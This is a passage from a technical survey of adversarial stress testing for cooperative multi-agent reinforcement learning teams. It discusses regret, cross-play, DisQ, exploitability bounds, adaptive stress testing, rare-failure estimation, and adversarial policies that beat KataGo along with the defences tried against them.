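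The replacements, which come from another training run, work well enough with their teammates against the scripted opponent. Replacing either agent 1 or agent 2 undoes most of the damage, which suggests that the two agents' habits conflict. If only replacing agent 1 had helped, agent 1 would be the more likely cause. The scripted column is needed because agents from different training runs can be incompatible for reasons unrelated to the adversary, as Lauffer and colleagues found in Overcooked.

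To check whether the situation was winnable, the tester freezes the adversary, trains a copy of the team against it as a control and measures the new score. A high score proves that some team could have done well, but a low score proves little because the retraining may have failed. That probably happened when Haynes and Sen's predators couldn't learn to catch a prey that ran in a straight line. Gleave and colleagues' blinding test showed that the humanoid runner could have won without any retraining.

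### Damage and regret

Suppose a team normally gets a return of 100, which adversary A cuts to 30 and adversary B cuts to 60. The best possible team would have got 35 against A and 95 against B. The team therefore lost 5 points through its own mistakes against A and 35 against B, so B exposes the larger fault even though A reduces the return more.

This difference between the best possible return and the actual one is the regret:

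$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\nu)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\nu)-V(\pi,\nu)$$

The best response $\nu^*$ minimises the team's return, so a tester looking for it would choose A. A is the right choice for estimating how badly the team could do, but B is more useful for finding something to repair.

The best possible return is usually unknown, but a retrained team's return gives a lower bound for it. If retraining reaches only 80 against B, the estimated regret is 20 instead of 35. Apart from sampling error, this estimate can be too low but not too high. A tester who finds no regret may therefore have a good team or a bad retraining run. Regret also includes every kind of avoidable mistake, so the tester still needs the other controls to show that the team failed to coordinate.

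### Searching for situations with high regret

A tester can also keep the opponent fixed and search for starting positions that a team handles badly. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* with a method called MADRID. They applied it to TiZero, a system that had trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football. TiZero controls the ten outfield players, and the game's built-in AI controls the goalkeeper.

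MADRID estimates regret with 51 reference policies, which consist of 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three scripted bots. For a starting position $\theta$ and a reference policy $\pi_R$, the estimate is

$$V^\theta(\pi_R,\pi_T)-V^\theta(\pi_T,\pi_T)$$

where $\pi_T$ is TiZero and the second policy in each bracket is the opponent. A goal for the first side counts as 1, a goal for the opponent as −1 and no goal as 0. If the ball starts in front of an empty net, both the reference policy and TiZero will score, so the regret is zero. It is high only if the reference policy does better than TiZero from the same position.

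The search divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts, and keeps one position for each combination of cell and reference policy. At each step, it picks a stored position, shifts the players and the ball slightly at random, and plays games of 128 steps. The new position replaces the stored one in its cell if its estimated regret is higher. Storing positions by cell prevents the search from returning hundreds of versions of the same mistake. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search for 5,000 steps with three random seeds, and each run took about eight and a half days.

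On random starting positions, TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies, so ordinary testing would have revealed no problem. In about 90% of the positions MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored in about 70% of the games from those positions.

TiZero often passed to players who were clearly offside, and sometimes shot at its own goal. It also shot from narrow angles. Its players always sprinted, and three defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball. In other situations, a player didn't pass to a better-placed teammate, or the whole team ran back to defend and left its only attacker without support. Those last two faults look like coordination failures, while shooting from a narrow angle is an individual mistake.

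Many of the positions began as random placements that might never occur in a real match. But unfamiliarity with them can't fully explain the failures, because most of the reference policies were earlier versions of TiZero.

The regret estimates are probably too high because each one averages only four repetitions and the archive keeps the highest. If TiZero and the reference policy are equally good in a position, and every game ends in a goal for either side with equal probability, the true regret is zero, but the estimate will be 1 or more about 14% of the time. A search that tries thousands of positions will keep many of these overestimates, so the tester should replay the stored positions in new games before reporting their regret.

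In the running example, the stored positions could have different starting points for the pursuer and the four agents, and retrained teams could serve as the reference policies. The tester could also run the search after training an adversary, to find the positions from which the adversary does the most avoidable damage.

### Cross-play

Cross-play tests policies against opponents or partners with which they did not train. The results fit in a matrix, with one row per team and one column per adversary. In this invented example, each of three teams has an adversary trained specifically against it:

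| | Adversary for team 1 | Adversary for team 2 | Adversary for team 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Team 2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Team 3 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Team 1 does badly only against its own adversary, so its weakness is probably a habit that the other teams don't share. The adversary for team 3 hurts both team 2 and team 3, which suggests they share a weakness. It also does more damage to team 2 than team 2's own adversary does. Training for team 2's adversary must therefore have got stuck, and looking only at the diagonal, where each team faces its own adversary, would have overestimated team 2.

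Sun and colleagues used cross-play to study how opponents change when both sides learn. They trained 30 generations of pursuers and evaders in alternating stages with an actor-critic method. In each game, eight pursuers chased 30 evaders on a 40 by 40 grid, and a pursuer caught an evader by moving onto its square. They then tested every generation of evaders against every generation of pursuers.

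When each side had trained only against the latest version of the other, evaders learned to escape a given generation of pursuers, lost the skill and later regained it. This pattern, called a policy cycle, can't be seen in a chart of each generation's results against its contemporaries because the opponent changes at every step. Training against past opponents helped, as it did in the drone studies. The cycles were weaker when only the pursuers trained this way and disappeared when both sides did.

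The swings in performance shrank over the first 30 generations but grew again when the researchers continued to about 100, so the earlier shrinkage did not mean the two sides had reached an equilibrium.

Sun and colleagues also averaged each generation's results against all opposing generations and compared them with the results of policies trained in simpler ways. Evaders from the arms race did better than evaders trained against random pursuers or against one competent set of pursuers. Pursuers from the arms race did not do significantly better than pursuers trained only against randomly moving evaders. The researchers conclude that an arms race helps evaders more than pursuers. That may be specific to this game, in which a single pursuer can make a capture and there are almost four evaders for each pursuer. The pursuers had little need for teamwork, so they may have had less to learn.

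### Replacing learned pursuers with scripts

In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, a frozen evader almost always escaped scripted pursuers but not learned ones. The researchers divided the arena into a 5 by 5 grid and measured how long the evader spent in each square during a game. Using only those 25 numbers, standard classifiers could identify with at least 96% accuracy which of the five pursuer teams the evader had faced. The differences were less clear in the researchers' plots when they used a finer grid.

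Such a map is an easy way to detect a change in behaviour that the score may not show. The evader always followed the same rule, but its path depends on where the pursuers are, so even a simple rule such as "run from the nearest pursuer" would produce different maps against different pursuers. Sharma and colleagues take the differences as a sign that the evader had learned several strategies, but a single simple rule could also explain them.

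In *Emergent reinforcement learning behaviors through novel testing conditions*, Zaroukian, Basak and colleagues (2021) trained a prey with three slower predators, then tested it against three faster ones that followed an interception script. The prey did well overall, but its results varied widely, and its starting position and speed explained little of the variation. Successful prey soon began to circle the arena, while unsuccessful prey often got cornered and then doubled back into the predators.

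To find out when the prey switched between these behaviours, the researchers measured its angle from the centre of the arena and calculated how much that angle varied over short periods. The results suggest that passing close to the centre triggered the circling. This is more useful than an average number of captures because it identifies something a designer could try to change. However, the test changed the predators' speed and policy together, so it can't show which of them affected the prey's performance. Testing slow scripted predators and fast learned ones as well would separate the two effects.

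### When the agents' predictions disagree

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for coordination failures without an adversary. They define a coordination failure in the usual way, as incompatible choices by agents that could each act well alone, and add that each agent is choosing the action it estimates to be best.

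Their method, DisQ, works on teams trained by Q-learning. In this kind of training, each agent learns to estimate the future return from every action it could take, which is called the action's Q-value. Since the agents share a reward, their highest Q-values in the same situation should roughly agree. DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\left|Q_i^{\max}(s)-Q_j^{\max}(s)\right|$$

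DisQ adds up the pairwise differences between the returns that agents expect from a starting position. Three agents that expect returns of 3.0, 2.8 and 1.0 have a total disagreement of 0.2 + 2.0 + 1.8 = 4.0. DisQ runs the game only if this total exceeds a threshold, which the tester sets so that about one position in ten passes. This avoids running games that seem unlikely to fail.

Gross and colleagues tried this on four tasks. In Simple Spread, two to six agents must cover a set of landmarks, and in Speaker Listener, one agent tells another which landmark to visit. The other two involve collecting coins and fighting zombies. The researchers chose starting positions either at random or with a genetic algorithm that searches for worse and worse ones. A game counted as a failure if its reward was in about the lowest 5% of rewards from random starts. The table shows the share of games that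 failed in five of the 16 combinations of task, team size and network type.

| Task and networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread, two agents, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread, three agents, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
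| Coin Collector, shared network | 8.6% | 13.2% | 15.3% | 25.0% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared network | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

DisQ raised the failure rate in 12 of the 16 combinations for random testing, but in only eight for genetic search. Gross and colleagues claim that DisQ improved both methods in most cases, which the failure rates for genetic search don't support. The clearer benefit is that testing with DisQ took fewer games. In the first row, genetic search found 1,008 failures in 4,444 games with DisQ and 2,691 in 25,000 games without it.

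In Coin Collector, too, the average hides the failures. Genetic search with DisQ selected games that were more extreme in both directions than random games. Nearly three times as many of them failed, yet their average reward was 28.7% higher.

In Knight Wizard Zombies, the agents' starting positions explained only 0.4% of the variation in reward, so no method of choosing them could have helped much. With a shared network, 85% of the failures never produced a large disagreement. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, 22% of the failures had a large disagreement at the start and another 60% developed one later. Monitoring the agents throughout the game would catch more of these failures, but would require running every game.

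Gross and colleagues also use the disagreement to explain why a game failed. In one of their two examples, the agents expected a return of about −40 and got −83. Their estimates differed by 4.5, but both were too high by about 43. The shared error was almost ten times as large as the disagreement, so the disagreement looks more like a warning sign than a cause. Agents that see different things may also disagree for good reasons. In the running example, an agent that can see the pursuer should expect a lower return than a teammate behind a wall.

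The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from a low reward alone whether coordination failed or one agent played poorly, so they checked how often failures coincided with visible coordination problems. In Simple Spread, agents with separate networks collided in 47.6% of failed games and 21.7% of the rest. With a shared network, the figures were 22.1% and 15.9%. Collisions were more common in failed games, but most failed games had none, and some of those may still have been coordination failures, such as two agents covering the same landmark without touching.

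DisQ doesn't work on most teams trained with PPO because it compares the agents' separate estimates of expected return. A PPO policy outputs action probabilities instead, and MAPPO agents usually share one critic. DisQ also requires access to the agents' networks.

### How many adversaries and how many games

Results vary from game to game because of starting positions and chance, and from adversary to adversary because each training run ends up with a different policy. Running more games reduces only the first kind of uncertainty. With $m$ adversaries and $n$ games against each, the standard error of the team's average score is

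$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_G^2}{mn}}$$

where $\sigma_A$ is the spread between adversaries and $\sigma_G$ the spread between games against the same adversary. Suppose these are 0.6 and 1 in the running example. One adversary and 10,000 games give a standard error of 0.60. Ten adversaries and 100 games each give 0.19, with a tenth as many games. A tester with only one adversary can't even estimate $\sigma_A$, so the results will look far more precise than they are.

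Training more adversaries also improves the chance of finding a weakness. If one training run in five discovers it, a single run will miss it 80% of the time, five runs 33% and ten runs 11%. A team's lowest score tends to fall as the number of adversaries grows, so a fair comparison between two teams uses the same number for each.

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested single simulated robots, not teams, against attackers that slightly alter what the robot observes. For one type of attack, they trained attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences. The settings that produced the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence were mostly different from those that worked best against another. A tester who tunes an adversary against one team and reuses its settings on a second may therefore conclude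 that the second team is more robust when the adversary is badly tuned for it.

In their main tests, Andam and colleagues tested each robot against 2,328 attackers. On a walking task, the training method with the highest ordinary reward, 6,403, scored lowest under its strongest attack, at 185. Their own method had an ordinary reward of 4,627 and scored 2,155 under its strongest attack. They found that averaging over all attackers can rank a robot that occasionally fails catastrophically above one that never does. They recommend reporting the average score against the most damaging few per cent of attackers. With 20 attackers and a cut-off of 10%, that is the average of the two lowest scores.

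Averages can hide differences between teams too. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports results for one training method with three random seeds. The average success rates under attack were almost identical, at 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, but in the worst condition they were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. The study also restarted its attack five times in each game and kept the lowest success rate, which was 3 to 8 percentage points below the result from a single start.

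Training thousands of adversaries would take a lot of computing time. Andam and colleagues used about 8,300 processor-hours per task to test six training methods. For another type of attack, they also tried smaller random samples of 7 to 56 settings. None produced an attacker stronger than the best one from the full search, but the larger samples came closer. A few dozen varied adversaries may be a reasonable compromise for a small pursuit arena.

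The statistical analysis should also account for how the games are grouped. Gross and colleagues repeated each test 25 times and compared average rewards across repetitions, because games within a repetition aren't independent. But for the failure rates, they pooled all the games and treated them as independent. A genetic search that finds one bad region may produce hundreds of similar failures from it, so the failure-rate results are less certain than they appear.

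Repeating a test on the same frozen team shows how reliable the result is for that team, but not whether another team trained the same way would have the same weakness. To claim that MAPPO produces fragile teams, a tester would need to train several teams from different seeds and then several adversaries against each.

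## What the results show about robustness

However many adversaries a tester trains, each one gives only an upper limit on how well the team does in its worst case. For a frozen team $\pi$ and any adversary $\nu$ that the tester has found,

$$\min_{\nu'}V(\pi,\nu')\le V(\pi,\nu)$$

A team's worst-case return is usually impossible to calculate, but it can be no higher than the team's score against any one adversary, which the tester can measure. Suppose a team scores 100 against ordinary opponents and 60 against the first adversary, so its worst case is at most 60. A later adversary with more training cuts the score to 20. The team was frozen between the two tests, so its worst case was already 20 or lower when the tester measured 60.

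A successful attack therefore proves a weakness, as long as the tester has played enough games and some other team could have done better. Failure to find an attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, because even if the first adversary had left the team's score at 98, the second could still have cut it to 20.

### Learning a best response to a fixed policy

In game theory, a policy's exploitability is the gap between the result that perfect play guarantees and the policy's result against a best response. If the best possible team could guarantee 50 in the example, the score of 20 would mean that this team's exploitability is at least 30. The earlier score of 60 would not have revealed any exploitability.

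In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) measured how close a learned adversary comes to finding a player's true exploitability. Their method freezes one player and trains the other by reinforcement learning combined with tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and uses the frozen player's own policy to predict its replies. They tested it in two-player Texas hold'em poker against three very simple bots whose exploitability is known exactly, and compared it with local best response, an older method designed for poker. The table gives the exploitability each method found, in big blinds (compulsory bets) per game.

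| Bot | True exploitability | Learned adversary | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned adversary found only 69% of the exploitability of a bot that calls every bet, even though such a bot is about as predictable as an opponent can be. Local best response did better against this bot because it assumes that the opponent always calls. It did worse against the random bot because fully exploiting that bot takes several steps of lookahead, which the method lacks. Each result is a lower bound, so a tester can run both methods and keep the larger figure, which here is at least 98.9% of the true exploitability for all three bots.

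A failed attack was even less informative in chess. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and attacked copies saved at different stages of its training. The adversary learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 steps but none of the later ones. Those later copies were not especially strong, since the program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. The researchers think the adversary never won by chance and so had nothing to learn from, like a pursuer that never makes a capture.

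A strong opponent doesn't necessarily inflict large losses. In Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, a nearly perfect program beat a badly trained one but won only about 30% of what a best response could have. Similarly, a rock, paper, scissors player who chooses at random can't lose on average, but only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

In Leduc poker, calculating the exact best response takes 30 microseconds, while learning an approximate one took 150 seconds. A tester with a very small grid arena may also be able to calculate the team's worst case exactly. But even on a 5 by 5 grid, five players can occupy about 9.8 million combinations of squares, not counting which sites the team has visited. In larger games, testers have to learn an approximation instead, and the attacks on the chess and Go programs used 68 of Google's specialised processors for a day.

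*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for difficult football positions, as a fast alternative because it needs no training. However, searching over starting positions can't uncover a new way of playing.

### How bad and how often

If a learned pursuer makes no captures in 300 independent episodes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it catches an agent in at most about 1% of episodes. A pursuer with a true capture rate of $p$ would make no captures in 300 episodes with probability $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. When there are no captures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes.

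The limit applies only to this pursuer, this team and the kind of starting positions used in the test. Another pursuer might catch an agent in every episode, and running more episodes against the first pursuer would not reveal this.

If a learned pursuer catches an agent in 90% of episodes, the team is vulnerable to that pursuer, but the capture rate doesn't measure how often the team will meet a similar one. A warehouse team that fails only when a vehicle performs an elaborate sequence of feints may be adequate if nobody wants to attack it, but the same failure is more serious if the team guards the warehouse against thieves.

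### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. A learner controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor noise or pedestrian movements, and the system under test responds. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats the simulator as a black box that returns the likelihood of each disturbance and whether a failure occurred. The learner can be a tree search or a reinforcement learning algorithm such as trust region policy optimisation, the predecessor of PPO.

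The usual reward at each step is

$$g_t=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the system fails}\\ -d & \text{if the game ends without a failure}\\ \log p_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the disturbance. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), $R_E$ is generally 0. The miss distance $d$ measures how far the system was from failing and guides the learner towards failures. The logarithm is there because the probabilities of successive disturbances multiply while rewards add up. For example, one failure might need a sensor blackout with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another might need three gusts of wind with a probability of 1 in 20 each. The three gusts together have a probability of 1 in 8,000. The blackout costs the learner 6.9 and the gusts cost it 9.0, so it prefers the blackout.

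*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions, and found several categories of near mid-air collision, which were reported to the system's developers. The results became part of the certification case that led RTCA, an American aviation standards body, to accept the system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) later applied the method to self-driving cars. It found that deep reinforcement learning discovered failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and did so more efficiently.

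Rewarding likely disturbances can lead a learner to produce only ordinary ones and never cause a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. Including the miss distance in the reward normally prevents this, but a useful distance is not always available. They simulated a car approaching a pedestrian and replaced the usual learner with Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems with very rare rewards. It found failures without using the distance, in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

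A pursuit test fits this framework only partly. A tester can estimate the probabilities of sensor noise and starting positions, but a hostile pursuer chooses its moves, so they have no natural distribution. One workable compromise is to record how ordinary pursuers move and penalize the learned pursuer for departing from that behaviour. Training would then search for the least unusual behaviour that makes the team fail.

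### Estimating the rate of rare failures

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied agents that fail too rarely for ordinary testing to catch reliably. One was a simulated humanoid that learned to stand up in fewer than 300,000 training episodes and then fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. There is a 6.5% chance that 300,000 random test episodes would include no falls.

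Their remedy is a network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The network can't learn much from the finished agent, which hardly ever fails, so they train it on records from earlier in the agent's training, when failures were common. To search for a failure, the tester draws many starting conditions, runs the agent only from the one the network rates most likely to cause failure, and repeats this until the agent fails.

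Choosing dangerous starting positions makes the agent look worse than it is, but the tester can correct for this exactly. If a starting position $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in ordinary use and the tester draws it with probability $q(x)$, each failure from that position counts as $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\,c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if game $j$ ended in failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose one start in 1,000 is risky, and the team fails half the time from risky starts and never from the others. The true failure rate is then 0.05%. A tester who draws risky starts half the time will see about 250 failures in 1,000 games. Each failure has weight 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is $250\times0.002/1000$, which is also 0.05%. With random starts, the tester would probably see no failures in 1,000 games.

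Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car that must avoid the walls. They counted estimates of the failure rate as good enough if 95% of them were within a factor of three of the true rate.

| Task | Episodes with random starts | Episodes with predicted dangerous starts |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
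| Estimate the failure rate, car | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid. In random testing, 36 versions never fell, which left them no basis for choosing among those 36. The version they chose by testing with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

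The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. If a team develops a new weakness late in training, the predictor may rate positions that expose the weakness as safe, and the estimated failure rate will probably be too low. The search also covers only starting positions that occur in ordinary use, and it doesn't include an opponent that learns. In a pursuit game, the method could estimate how often a team fails against one fixed pursuer, but it would have to start again for a different pursuer.

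The same weights would correct the failure rates measured on archives of difficult arenas, provided the tester knows how likely each layout was to be included in the test and how common it is in ordinary use.

### A Go program that loses to a weak player

The best evidence on how attacks and defences develop comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. Go has no teams or pursuit, but the adversary is trained in broadly the same way, by playing against a frozen program and learning to beat it. The adversary uses a form of tree search instead of PPO.

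In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with search, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, far more than it needs to beat any human, and 72% when it used 10 million. Training the adversary took about a tenth of the computing power used to train KataGo.

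The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it easily. Its strategy, called a cyclic attack, is to form a small group of stones that KataGo surrounds, then surround KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but keeps estimating a high probability of winning, even after the ring is lost.

The result is more striking because KataGo is ordinarily so strong. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Before the match, he said that beating such a program in an even game was currently impossible, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

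### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to protect Go programs. KataGo's developer had already begun using the first in December 2022, by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions that resemble the attack. This worked against the original adversary. A KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, beat it in 94.1% of games, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

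New adversaries then beat the defended networks. One learned a larger version of the cyclic attack. Another learned a different attack, called the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture as expected because the rules forbid repeating a position.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and they then trained a new adversary against the improved program. For the third defence, they trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might misjudge large rings, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

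| Program | Visits per move | Adversary | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Original | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Original, trained further | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift attack | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | New cyclic attack | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | New cyclic attack | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Larger cyclic attack | 75% |
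| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger cyclic attack | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Adversary from the last round | 42% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Separately trained adversary | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Separately trained adversary | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Original, trained further | 78% |

Each network faced a different adversary, so the rise from 47% to 75% at 4,096 visits doesn't mean that KataGo became more fragile between 2023 and 2024. The defences did have some effect. The separately trained adversary in the table won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but almost none at 4,096, whereas the original attack kept working against the undefended program at far higher visit counts. The defences also made the nine-round program weaker at ordinary play. It lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo it had started from.

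In three of the nine rounds, the new adversary did badly against the program it was training to beat, but the adversary from the last round later beat all of those programs. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. A tester who stopped after one of those failed attacks might have wrongly called the program robust.

The results rule out the convolutional network as the sole cause of the vulnerability. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against the vision transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that only plays itself may never explore the positions that it evaluates wrongly. They also cite a 2024 study in which a hybrid of the two network types was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable to some cyclic positions.

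It is unclear how well these attacks work today. The most recent network tested dates from May 2024 and is of an older, smaller type than the one KataGo's training site introduced that month. Shin's match was an ordinary contest and didn't test the weakness.

### A retrained team needs a new adversary

The team that scored 20 against its second adversary scores 90 after its designers retrain it against that adversary. This shows improvement against only one opponent. The minimum score over all adversaries has to be searched for again, because the old adversary was trained against the original team, not the retrained team $\pi'$. A new adversary trained against $\pi'$ might cut the score to 35.

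In Go, the defended programs consistently learned to beat the attack they had trained against. *Adversarial policies in Go* calls defending against a fixed attack "quick and easy". Testing only against the attack used in training would have made every one of these defences look successful.

In both the robot and StarCraft experiments, policies trained against one attack remained vulnerable to others. New adversaries beat Gleave and colleagues' repaired runners, and teams trained against the Wolfpack attack usually lost under the interaction-breaking one. Peng and colleagues kept their neutral agents fixed while retraining the StarCraft team, so we cannot infer from its recovery how it would perform with new neutral agents. The team's training had also not stabilised by the end. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine learning models, describes a similar cycle outside games.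 Researchers responded to training on one-step attacks with multi-step attacks, and to those with a defence called distillation, which other attacks then defeated.

The attack a new adversary finds can depend on where its training starts. Tseng and colleagues usually continued training an existing adversary, which tends to find a variant of the old attack. They discovered the gift attack by starting from an early copy of the original adversary, from before it had learned the cyclic attack. A tester should therefore try both starting points, and preferably also an untrained adversary.

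Most of the computing should go to training the adversary. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them. A team that holds out against an adversary trained for a few minutes may do so only because the adversary needed more training. It helps to report, alongside the adversary's score, how much computing its training took, because a weakness that takes a year of computing to find is less worrying than one that takes an hour.

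### Does robustness to one disturbance carry over to another?

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of robustness in cooperative learning. It covers 18 tasks, none of them pursuit tasks, in four areas: robot hands that handle objects together, groups of quadrotor drones, traffic lights, and voltage control in power grids. The agents learned with MADDPG, MAPPO or HAPPO, an algorithm related to MAPPO for agents with different roles.

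The researchers count 82,620 experiments, from 5 random seeds, 18 tasks, 34 training configurations and 27 test conditions. They trained 3,060 teams and tested each one under all 27 conditions. The study took about 230,000 GPU hours.

One of the 27 conditions is undisturbed, and the other 26 come from 13 disturbances. Six disturbances affect what agents observe, six affect their actions, and one changes the environment, for example the mass of an object. The observation and action disturbances range from random noise to learned attacks, and each affects either all agents weakly or one agent strongly. For each disturbance, Li, Mao and colleagues measured robustness, which is the team's return while the disturbance continues, and resilience, which is its return after the disturbance stops, starting from whatever situation it left behind. In the running example, a robust team would keep visiting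 sites with faulty sensors, and a resilient one would recover once its sensors worked again, even if its members had ended up in the same corner.

Teams that cooperated well in normal conditions also tended to be robust and resilient under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. A high score in normal conditions is therefore least useful for predicting robustness and resilience under the severe conditions that a stress test is meant to create.

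Robustness to one type of disturbance poorly predicted robustness to another. Correlations between observation, action and environment disturbances were significantly lower than those within each type. The same was true when the researchers compared disturbances to a single agent with disturbances to the whole team. They say that robustness "can not generalize", which goes too far, since a lower correlation can still be well above zero. The first comparison also seems to use 156 correlations, but 13 disturbances form only 78 pairs. The analysis may have counted each pair twice, which would make the statistics look stronger than they are.

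The study measures robustness by averaging a team's scores over all disturbances, not by taking its worst score. A team that scores 95 under twelve disturbances and 10 under a thirteenth therefore averages about 88. To find the low score, a tester has to look at the results for each disturbance separately.

Some training choices made a consistent difference. A higher learning rate for the critic helped. The $\lambda$-weighted advantage estimate (GAE) and shared network parameters, both standard in PPO training, made teams worse on average. Sharing had greatly helped on the StarCraft maps, though, and Li, Mao and colleagues still recommend it for teams of identical agents. With the best settings for each task, robustness rose by 35% on average and ordinary performance by 53%. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the settings using the same measures they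 reported.

A hostile pursuer, faulty sensors and a lost teammate each need a separate test, because passing one test is weak evidence about the others.

### From the simulator to real robots

Nearly all these results come from simulators, and an adversary may exploit an error in the simulator instead of a weakness in the team. For example, simulated robots might slide past each other in ways real ones can't, or react without the delay of a real radio link.

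The remedy is to take the adversary out of the simulator. Write $V_{\text{real}}$ for the return with physical robots. The inequality holds for this return too:

$$\min_{\nu'}V_{\text{real}}(\pi,\nu')\le V_{\text{real}}(\pi,\nu)$$

If the adversary $\nu$, which learned in simulation, still does damage in a fair number of physical games, that proves the real team has a weakness. If it fails, the real team may still have the weakness that $\nu$ exploited in simulation, because the adversary's timing could be slightly wrong for the real robots. The real team may also have faults that no simulated adversary could find.

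There is still little evidence from physical robots. Llanes and colleagues' small drones lured their pursuers into a collision, but we don't know how reliably they can do this. Li, Mao and colleagues ran their 82,620 tests in simulation, although two of the study's four areas use simulators that allow policies to be transferred directly to physical robots with the same dynamics.

Some weaknesses found in simulation should transfer to real robots better than others. If two agents both head for the northern site whenever a pursuer stands between them, the fault is in their decisions and will probably persist through small changes in speed or friction. A collision that depends on a turn at exactly the right moment may disappear under the same changes. Before using real robots, a tester can vary the masses, delays and sensor noise in the simulator and check whether the attack still works. These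 changes should stay within the range the team is supposed to handle, because otherwise a new failure may have nothing to do with the adversary.

### Does the adversary have realistic powers?

A learned adversary can practise against an exact copy of the team for millions of games, which few real opponents could do. The Go adversaries could also feed any position into the frozen program's network and read off its likely reply, both in training and while choosing moves in a match.

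Attackers needed these powers much more to find the weakness than to exploit it. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries still won 13% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits when it played without any search, and therefore without consulting the program's network during play. A member of the research team learned the original cyclic attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Opponents also share what they learn, so only one of them needs the access.

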